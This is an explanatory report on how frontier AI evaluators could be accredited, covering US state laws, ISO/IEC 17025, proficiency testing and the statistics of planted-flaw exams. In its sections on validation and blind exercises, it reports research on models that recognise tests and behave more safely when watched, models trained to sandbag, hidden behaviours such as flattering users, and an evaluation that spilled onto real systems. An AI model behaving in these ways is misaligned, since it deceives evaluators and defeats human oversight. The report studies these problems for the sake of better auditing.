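# Who should accredit frontier AI evaluators: accreditation bodies, government AI institutes or new oversight agencies

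## What it means to accredit an AI evaluator, and who does it now

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities and let some outsiders test them too. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or audits the safety practices of the company behind it. Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. The accreditor is the body with the authority to make that finding, whatever its legal form.

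Accreditation is long established and routine in other fields, where accreditors assess medical laboratories, product inspectors and the firms that certify factories. It has barely begun for frontier AI. In 2026 several American states passed laws on the subject and members of Congress put forward competing proposals, but developers still mostly decide which evaluators to trust.

An accreditor would have to judge several kinds of work that call for different skills. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. A red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, may never have examined a company's internal controls, while an auditor who does that well may not know whether a test of hacking ability was hard enough.

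### The chain of trust

Suppose a developer says its new model will not help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The developer benefits if people believe this, so it gives an outside evaluator access to the model. The evaluator's biologists spend some weeks trying to get useful help from the model, with its safeguards on and off, and compare the results with what a similar group manages using only a search engine. They report that the model added little to what people could do with the search engine alone.

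A regulator can now rely on the report instead of the developer's word, but it still has to trust the evaluator. Most readers of the report cannot find out whether the biologists were good enough and had enough time, whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, or whether the evaluator helped to design the safeguards it later examined. An accreditor can investigate these questions. Its assessors look at the evaluator's staff, methods, past work, ownership and contracts, perhaps watch a test in progress, and then state that the evaluator is competent to run biological-misuse tests on language models. The list of tests or audits for which an evaluator holds accreditation is called its scope. An evaluator with biology in its scope may not be accredited to test for cyberattack risks.

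Someone must also check the accreditor. General accreditation bodies, which work across many industries, have to meet an international standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011, and peers from other countries inspect them against it. A government agency answers to ministers, legislators and courts. A body set up by the AI companies would answer to the same companies whose systems the evaluators assess.

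Accreditation is a finding about the evaluator, not about whether the model is safe, and an accredited evaluator can still get a model wrong. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions it examined, and that evaluators should reassess a language model when its developer releases an update. On that view, nobody should treat a good result for one model as a good result for its developer.

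Accreditation also does not by itself give an evaluator access to the models it needs to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluation in which evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and report findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and other infrastructure. It adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and to continue their work over time. An accreditor can examine all of this on paper, but developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Even an evaluator with excellent staff and no conflicts of interest may see only what the developer shows it. Smith, McKenzie and Jones, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describe an evaluation under those terms as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". An accreditor therefore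 has to consider the terms on which evaluators work as well as their qualifications, or its approval will make weak evaluations look more credible.

### Certificates, designations, licences and registers

Several neighbouring words get mixed up with accreditation, and laws do not use them consistently.

Certification is a statement about the thing under examination: a product, a management system, sometimes a person. The certifier issues the certificate, and the accreditor vouches for the certifier. The accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, for example, now jointly offer an examination of a firm's controls together with certification of its AI agents, with fresh technical tests every quarter, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports. Such a certificate is worth about as much as the competence of the people who carried out the tests, and accreditation is one way to establish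 that competence. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the point.)

Designation is approval by a public authority under a law. American laws and bills tend to call an evaluator approved this way an independent verification organization, or IVO. California's SB 813, for instance, lets a state agency designate IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A designating authority may vet evaluators itself or rely on another body's accreditation.

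A licence goes further than a designation because nobody may do the work without one. Bills don't always use the word in this sense. Ohio's HB 628 would create a voluntary IVO "license", which is in effect a designation because evaluators could keep working without it.

California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The state will then know who is in the business, which is useful for handling complaints and for later regulation, but registration does not mean the state has found an auditor competent.

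### How developers choose evaluators today

At a workshop in October 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework setting out which outside evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the discussion. Ahmad led red-teaming work at OpenAI, which hires such evaluators, so the complaint came from a buyer. An accreditor provides both missing pieces of information, because it judges whether an evaluator is trustworthy and defines the areas that judgement covers. At the same workshop Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

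Outside evaluation has grown since then, but the gap Ahmad described remains. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, outside evaluators usually get to work on a frontier model when its developer either opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. In both cases, the developer largely controls what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public can read and how people interpret the results. Evaluators have also reported restricted access to details of the models and very short deadlines.

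In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sought to open itself to scrutiny by choosing the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are not yet any standards for what information these evaluators should have or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

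Some of the evaluators that developers choose may be the best available, but buyers, legislators and the public have no independent way to tell. A developer that wanted a lenient evaluator could describe its choice in the same words.

### The White House accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside evaluation does not narrow the gap. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or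 evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reprints much of the text. Under the third layer, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will carry out "independent assessments" of whether the controls are operating as intended. That sentence uses "independent" twice without defining it, and "partner with" leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. Checking controls is also closer to auditing than to experimenting on a model, so a laboratory with a strong record of testing for dangerous capabilities would not automatically be the right partner.

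Desai makes the same complaint more broadly, saying that the accord does not settle who qualifies to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman would gain if accreditation became the norm, but the accord's wording supports Desai's complaint.

The signatories might fill in the missing definitions later, since Mascellino reports that they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies under evaluation would then be writing the qualifications of their own evaluators. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official answer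 to a run of AI safety failures, but notes that a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" keeps a tougher regime possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

### The authorities that laws and bills name

State legislatures have gone further than the White House. The table follows the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which covers developments up to October 2026. CAISI, in the fifth row, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre.

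| Law or bill | Status | Who approves evaluators | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Voluntary designation |
| Connecticut omnibus law | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No authority named | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | Voluntary licence |
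| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Licence |

Sources differ on the number of the Connecticut bill. Kalkar and colleagues give HB 5222, but searching by subject and date as well may help readers find the text. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

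The Illinois law is the only enacted measure in the table that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an annual independent audit concerned with catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies. Those are the right requirements, but the law doesn't assign any body to decide who meets them. Presumably the developer will judge this first, when it hires an auditor, and the state will be able to dispute that judgement only afterwards.

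In California, by contrast, an authority approves evaluators but developers have no duty to use them. An auditor with a California designation would be a natural choice for a developer that has to comply with the Illinois law, and this may well be how the designation first becomes useful in practice. However, the Illinois law, as the survey describes it, gives the designation no legal weight. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can obtain what the survey calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Because a favourable evaluation can then help the company in court, a careless choice of evaluator can harm the opposing party.

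The two federal proposals are closer than they look in the table, since CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. The FRONTIER AI Act would also have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, so the centre's staff would matter under either proposal.

The offices in the state rows all have general remits. A government operations agency, a consumer protection department and an attorney general have legal powers and public mandates, but no legislature created any of them to judge whether a test of an AI model is sound. Naming such an office in the statute settles who signs the approval, but someone still has to vet the evaluators. The office could build its own staff for this, borrow staff from elsewhere in government or rely on an outside accreditor.

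### Three candidates and five tests

Three kinds of institution could vet AI evaluators. General accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, already accredit laboratories, inspectors and certifiers across many industries. Government AI institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, have staff who test frontier models. A dedicated oversight body would exist only to approve and supervise AI evaluators, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies.

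Whichever body accredits evaluators, its staff must be able to tell a good evaluation from a bad one, which is harder than it sounds. The Center for Democracy and Technology judges it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers want, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. An accreditor without this expertise would end up checking paperwork. How much expertise it needs, and of what kind, depends on its remit. Kalkar and colleagues object that current laws and bills focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risk, and they want IVOs to examine ordinary uses as well, such as software that screens job applicants. If legislators took that advice, experience across many industries would matter more, and skill in testing frontier models somewhat less.

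Independence from AI companies is hard to combine with expertise. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them are developers' own staff or contractors. An accreditor that wants knowledgeable assessors will have to hire from the same group. The test of independence covers money, careers and habits of thought as well as ownership.

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. An accreditor shuts some organisations out of a market and lends public credibility to others, so people will ask who gave it that power and how they can contest its decisions. Opinion polls give only a little guidance on who should have this power. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the organisation Fathom in which 56 per cent of Americans said they would entrust the development of AI guardrails to independent experts. The result shows support for experts in general but doesn't settle who should choose them.

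International recognition matters because developers release the same model in many countries at once. If each country vets evaluators separately, evaluators will pay for the same scrutiny several times or stay out of the smaller markets. Recognition also has to be mutual. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, contributed annotation and later test design but had no documented part in running the models. A country in that position may hesitate to accept other countries' approvals as equal to its own judgement.

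The remaining test is whether an accreditor can keep pace with changes in AI models. Developers update their models often, and a method that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's, for instance because the new model can detect testing. Ohio's bill would allow the state to revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete. To use that power well, the Attorney General's office would need to recognize that the methods are obsolete before the evaluator's clients do.

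## Setting the criteria and testing whether an evaluator meets them

Because accreditation covers a stated kind of work, whoever designs a scheme has to pick the work before writing the criteria.

### Choosing what to accredit

Suppose a new model might help people break into computer networks. One evaluator runs a capability test, giving the model hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. Another audits the developer's safety framework, the document that lists the dangers the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model proves dangerous. A certifier might instead examine the company's management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for AI work. Someone may also want proof that the individuals doing these assessments are qualified.

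*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes its main distinction between tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, and audits, certification and accreditation, which check a claim, the person making it or the assessor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, scores developers' frameworks against weighted criteria. One framework scored 25 per cent on external vetting of the developer's testing protocols because it provided for outside input only where the company thought fit and named no organisations. Assigning that score requires careful reading and a sense of good practice, but no skill in eliciting a model's capabilities.

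International standards already exist for the bodies that do each kind of work.

| Work | What the evaluator concludes | Standard for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | How a model performs on specified tasks | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories |
| Audit of a safety framework, as inspection | Whether the company's practices meet a set of requirements | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies |
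| Audit of a safety framework, as verification | Whether a claim by the company is true | ISO/IEC 17029, for validation and verification bodies |
| Certification of an AI management system | Whether the system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Certification of individuals | Whether a person has stated skills | ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people |

The choice between inspection and verification matters for laws like the one in Illinois. An inspector may use professional judgement about general requirements, such as whether safeguards are adequate. A verifier determines whether a specific claim is true, for example that the developer ran every test in its framework and no result crossed a threshold. Verification gives a clearer answer, but a developer with a vague framework makes few claims worth verifying. Legislators who want auditors to judge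 whether the precautions are good enough, as well as whether the company did what it said, should lean towards inspection.

Management-system certification is the furthest along for AI (UKAS already runs a programme for it), but it is also the easiest to read too much into. IAS's *Testing Laboratories*, a guide from an American accreditation body, explains that ISO 9001 certification focuses on a laboratory's quality management, while accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 also covers its technical competence to perform particular tests. Similarly, a developer with an excellent management system can still have a dangerous model. IAS runs separate programmes for laboratories, inspection agencies and the certifiers of management systems and people, so an evaluator that both tests models and audits companies would normally need two accreditations.

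Scopes are narrow even within one standard, so a single evaluator may not have every skill a job needs. Kalkar and colleagues would then allow a consortium or specialist subcontractors, provided one lead organisation remains accountable.

### How deep the audit goes

A scope that lists only subjects doesn't show how deeply the evaluator looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. Each successive level adds time, access and breadth. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

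| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records, interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
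| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; short-notice visits to facilities, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered directly, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They did not expect AAL-3 or AAL-4 before 2027, and were very uncertain about that timing.

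The levels are meant to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about the part it examined. For example, an auditor may find a flagship chatbot well controlled while the developer's staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. The auditor's report would be accurate, but a reader who took it as a verdict on the developer would be badly misled.

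An accreditor could define an evaluator's scope by level as well as by type of test, for example "cyber capability tests, up to AAL-1". But the level an evaluator reaches depends partly on the access a developer gives it, which the accreditor cannot grant. The accreditor can find that an evaluator has the staff, security and financial independence for AAL-2 work, but each audit report has to state whether that audit reached AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues call for accredited organisations from AAL-2 upwards. For AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, they call for only standard conflict-of-interest disclosures and lighter independence rules. They note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, and so fall short even of AAL-1.

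### A hacking test under ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025 is a standard for laboratories that measure things like lead in drinking water. A common cyber test can help show how much of the standard applies to AI. The evaluator gives an AI agent software tools and a target computer with a secret string of text, the "flag", hidden on it. Finding the flag shows that the agent broke in. The evaluator sets dozens of such tasks, runs each several times and reports the success rate.

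Several requirements for laboratories carry over almost unchanged to AI evaluators. For example, any laboratory has to identify and deal with threats to its impartiality. For AI, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. An accreditor could easily add these conditions to its criteria. They may not be sufficient, since Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious gaps even in the forum's longer standard, AEF-1.

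The duties on records and reporting carry over too. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, European guidance on the standard, restates the rule that laboratories must report results accurately, clearly, unambiguously and objectively. AI evaluators often fall short. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) catalogues 101,955 reported results from 30 organisations and finds that 96.5 per cent of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. An accreditor could fix much of this with a template, but checking reports against it would still take some judgement. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts usually checked each evaluation against a published list of reporting criteria. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable, and a vote settled a few lasting disagreements.

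Other requirements, such as staff competence, need adapting. The evaluator has to define the skills each job needs and show that its staff have them. For a hacking test, these include computer security, statistics and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools and extra training. Staff who are bad at elicitation can report that a dangerous model is harmless. No recognised qualification covers elicitation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so for now an accreditor would have to judge people by their past work.

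The rules on facilities carry over surprisingly well to AI evaluation. A cyber evaluator has to make sure that the simulated computers work, just as a chemist has to control temperature and contamination. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the international network of government AI institutes. The two models tested in its cyber strand ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they were.

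Most laboratories have no real equivalent of containment. In July 2026 an OpenAI cyber evaluation led to an attack on real systems. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the preliminary disclosures and concludes that the test environment is part of the threat. Evaluators should therefore record the permitted targets, limit the agent's credentials and tools to those targets, and make sure the operator can stop a run. An accreditor's assessors could check all of this on site.

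### Validating and measuring

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory verifies a method by showing that it can perform the method properly, and validates a method by showing that the method suits its intended use. A laboratory that adopts a recognised standard method only has to verify it, but one that develops its own method must also validate it. *A011*, the guidelines of Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, makes accreditation conditional on finishing this validation by the time of the audit. Most frontier AI tests are developed in-house, so an accreditor that applied the Luxembourg rule strictly might be able to accredit very few evaluators.

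What would a validation file for the hacking test contain? *7.2.2 Validation of Methods* lists the usual performance characteristics of a method, among them its limit of detection, repeatability, robustness and bias. They can be translated:

- The limit of detection is the weakest dangerous ability that the test would reliably pick up.
- Repeatability is how far the score moves when the same evaluator runs the same test again.
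- Robustness is how far it moves when something incidental changes. In the joint exercise, rewording the instructions cut one model's average success on an easier set of tasks from 67.5 to 62.0 per cent.
- Bias could come from the grader, for instance an AI judge that is lenient towards partial answers.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes further steps of this kind. The institute calibrates automatic graders against human experts, compares models with human or AI baselines, and uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. Nobody can safely test the ability to cause a catastrophe directly, so the institute may use a harmless stand-in, which it then has to validate with experts in the field. The hacking test is one such stand-in. Breaking into a small practice machine is some evidence about whether a model could attack a defended power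 company, but someone has to test how strong that evidence is.

Requirements for measurement uncertainty also need adapting to AI tests. *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024) explains that accredited testing laboratories must evaluate or at least estimate the uncertainty of their results, and identify what contributes to it. In an AI test, the easiest contributor to see is chance. In the joint exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, with confidence intervals still wide after ten.

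More runs do not reduce the remaining contributions to uncertainty. If the evaluator chose poor tools for the agent, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of the wrong number. Graders also add uncertainty. In the exercise's separate tests for fraud and data leaks, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 22 and 27 per cent of the Farsi cases. An accreditor should therefore refuse an uncertainty statement that gives only a confidence interval over repeated runs. It should ask the evaluator to list the contributions, estimate each one where possible, and state which ones it cannot estimate.

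AI evaluation has no equivalent of traceability yet. A laboratory's scale gives meaningful readings because an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to the international definition of the kilogram, but there is no unit of hacking ability. ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories use certified reference materials or agreed methods when a measurement cannot be traced to international units. The nearest AI equivalent might be a reference model with frozen weights, which every evaluator could run through its test and report alongside its result for the new model. All the evaluators would need access to the weights, and somebody would have to decide what score the reference model should get, which nobody currently has the authority to do.

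Frontier models may also behave differently when tested. The standard's drafters had no reason to consider this problem, since a water sample, for example, contains the same amount of lead inside a laboratory as outside it. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, warns that models can tell testing from real use and may act more safely when they detect a test. A method can therefore be repeatable, robust and well documented, and still measure only how the model behaves under test. An accreditor could ask evaluators to look for signs that a model recognised the test and to report what they found, but there is not yet an accepted method for correcting the result.

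### When the method itself is wrong

Kalkar and colleagues object that an evaluator can apply a bad method perfectly. If the solutions to the hacking tasks are on the internet and the model saw them in training, even a well-run test measures memory rather than hacking ability. Accrediting the evaluator would then make people more likely to believe the result without making it more accurate.

ISO/IEC 17025 partly guards against this, because validation is supposed to show that a method is fit for its intended use. But the laboratory writes its own validation file, and the accreditor's assessors may know no more than the laboratory does about whether results on practice machines predict real attacks. The safeguard also weakens once a benchmark becomes a recognised standard method, because each new laboratory then only has to show that it can run the benchmark, and whether the benchmark was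 ever valid can go unexamined.

One option is to have someone other than individual evaluators answer the question. Forensic science has used "scientific foundation reviews", in which reviewers gather the evidence for a method and describe its capabilities and limits. Kalkar and colleagues want research bodies or measurement institutes to do similar work for AI. They point to nuclear regulation, where guidance on computer models of reactors includes comparing their predictions with experimental data. For the hacking test, a review might compare scores with the results of slower, more realistic studies in which people attempt an attack with and without the model's help. The AI Security Institute similarly treats its automated tests as indicators that should correlate with expert red-teaming and human studies, and it warns against drawing strong claims from automated testing alone. One review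 can serve every evaluator that uses the method, but the models may have changed by the time it is finished.

The other reply is to introduce the criteria in stages. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the approving body at first judge only what it can check now, which is technical and subject expertise and documented quality management. It would then require evaluators to use validated methods as these become available. Meanwhile, evaluators would have to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question they have been asked.

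Staging is the more practical reply, but during the first stage an accreditor would be approving well-organised evaluators whose tests nobody had validated, and many readers would notice only the accreditation. The accreditor could address this by listing each test in the scope of accreditation as validated or provisional, and requiring evaluators to repeat the label in every report. An accreditor that is unwilling to label most of its first entries provisional should probably wait.

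In early guidance, published before it changed its name in February 2025, the UK institute said the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An accreditor can still accredit evaluators, because telling a careful evaluator from a careless one takes much less knowledge than declaring a model safe, and the accreditor can test for the difference directly.

### Proficiency testing

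An assessor can inspect an evaluator's documents to learn what it intends to do and use proficiency testing to measure how well it does it. The test's organiser gives several laboratories the same case, which has a known or agreed answer, and compares their results. OIV's *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*, guidance from the intergovernmental wine organisation, lists proficiency testing among the measures laboratories should take, alongside validated methods, internal quality control and accreditation.

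When the answer is a number, the organiser usually scores each laboratory by how far its result is from the accepted value. If a laboratory reports x, the accepted value is X and the allowed spread is s, the score is z = (x − X) / s. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more, or −3 or less, is unsatisfactory. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers' own competence, impartiality and consistency. An AI accreditor could run the tests itself or rely on an organiser that meets this standard.

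For the hacking test, an organiser could send every evaluator the same frozen model and compare the success rates they report. For an audit, it could write a fictional company file with gaps. To test whether evaluators notice problems that a model conceals, it would have to train a model with a hidden problem and see who finds it.

The joint tests by government institutes are the closest so far to the frozen-model design, but they were not run as proficiency tests. Their purpose was to improve methods, not to rank the participants. Adan and colleagues examined three, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and found no later ones. Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leak tests in July 2025, so those tests could show where graders disagreed but not which institute was good at testing models.

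### What blind exercises have found

Researchers have, however, planted problems and asked others to find them. The results give an idea of what an accreditor could expect.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests than they could. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that so few models and a single team cannot yield reliable detection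 rates.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. An AI investigator with ten guesses per attempt found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent with the best of its extra tools. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but far less often on models that had learned it from examples.

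Given that spread, the same investigator would look excellent on one set of cases and poor on another, so an accreditor's pass mark means little until the organiser has measured how hard the cases are. The 56 models are also public, which makes them useful for practice, but an accreditor could not use them as a sealed exam.

People also seem to struggle to find planted problems. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 human auditors carried out 104 audits of 22 research records. They fully identified 17 per cent of the planted flaws and raised many false alarms.

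Two other trials are more useful for their design than for their scores. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test on models that predict how patients will fare. The researchers fixed their judging rules before training any model and measured the size of each flaw they planted. Among eight flaws that reversed the effect of a patient characteristic, the AI auditor found seven in all three of its runs and missed the eighth every time. The eighth changed the affected predictions least. Planting flaws of graded size in this way tells an accreditor roughly where an evaluator's limit of detection lies, as well as how many flaws it found. (A simple audit script found all eight, which is a useful warning against assuming that the cleverer auditor is the better one.)

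*CrossAudit* (2026) shows how such a trial can fail. A misdirected file rule exposed the answer key, and anyone could have reconstructed it anyway from the public program that generated the defects, so the trial could not claim to be blinded. The AI auditors also flagged all ten clean cases. Trials need clean cases because an evaluator that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

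These results suggest that an accreditor that required a 90 per cent detection rate now might find that no evaluator qualifies. But several of the cases were deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to how evaluators would do on more typical problems. It would be sensible to run the first rounds without consequences, learn what good evaluators can achieve on a given set of cases, and set the pass mark from that.

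### How many cases it takes

Suppose that a weak evaluator finds 60 per cent of planted problems and a strong one finds 90 per cent, that all the cases are equally hard, and that success on one case does not affect the chance of success on another. The number of problems found then follows the binomial distribution. With n cases, a detection rate of p and a pass mark of m, the chance of passing is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from m to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n.

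With 10 cases and a pass mark of 9, the weak evaluator passes in about 5 per cent of attempts. It finds exactly nine problems in about 4.0 per cent and all ten in about 0.6 per cent. The strong evaluator fails far more often than one might expect.

| Planted cases | Pass mark | Weak evaluator passes | Strong evaluator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 4% |

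With ten cases, the accreditor must either reject a quarter of the strong evaluators or accept a sixth of the weak ones. Twenty cases reduce both error rates to about one in twenty, but only because the strong and weak evaluators have such different detection rates. To distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent with similar error rates, the accreditor would need roughly 130 cases.

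Clean cases add to the total. Suppose the accreditor includes ten and allows two false alarms. An evaluator that wrongly flags half of all clean cases would pass about 5 per cent of the time, while one that flags a tenth of them would fail about 7 per cent of the time. Having to pass both parts of the test raises a strong evaluator's overall chance of failing to about 11 per cent.

The team in the UK exercise had 32 person-hours per model in its first phase, and did badly. At that rate, an evaluator would need 960 person-hours, or 24 working weeks for one person, to examine 20 models with planted problems and 10 clean ones and become accredited for a single type of audit. A scope that also covered biology would need a second set of cases. The organiser has to train the models, confirm that the planted problems are there, and replace the set whenever the answers leak.

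Planting several problems in each model reduces the number of models an accreditor needs, but by less than it seems. An evaluator that misreads a model may miss every problem in it, so the results are not independent. Free resits are also a bad idea, because a weak evaluator with a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt has about a one in seven chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

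A better way to save money is for all the evaluators in a field to take the same test in the same month, so that they can split the cost of building it and the organiser can retire the cases afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are tests. A few hidden cases a year would build up to a usable sample and would show how an evaluator performs when it is not trying to impress an accreditor. Developers would have to cooperate, since the planted model has to look like one submitted for a real evaluation.

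## Using a general accreditation body such as UKAS or ANAB

A government could ask a general accreditation body to accredit frontier AI evaluators. No such body appears to do this yet, although several now run programmes for other kinds of AI work.

### One British accreditor, several American ones

Britain has a single national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The government created it in 1995 by merging several public and private organisations, and later appointed it under 2009 regulations. It is a not-for-profit company funded mainly by the fees it charges. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), ministers set annual priorities for UKAS, the Secretary of State approves its appeals procedures, and either side can end the arrangement with twelve months' notice. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but the regulations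 behind it are.

An appendix lists the standards against which UKAS may accredit, including those for testing laboratories, inspection bodies, verifiers, certifiers of people, organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials. UKAS could therefore accredit an AI testing laboratory without new legislation.

UKAS accreditation also has official weight. According to the Department for Business and Trade's guide *Accreditation*, the government recognises only UKAS accreditation for organisations operating in the UK, apart from some exceptions under trade agreements. A company needs ministerial approval to put "accredited" in its name. Under the memorandum, the government will specify UKAS-accredited bodies when legislation requires testing of a kind that accreditation covers. If Parliament made outside evaluation of frontier models compulsory, UKAS would accredit the evaluators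 unless ministers decided otherwise.

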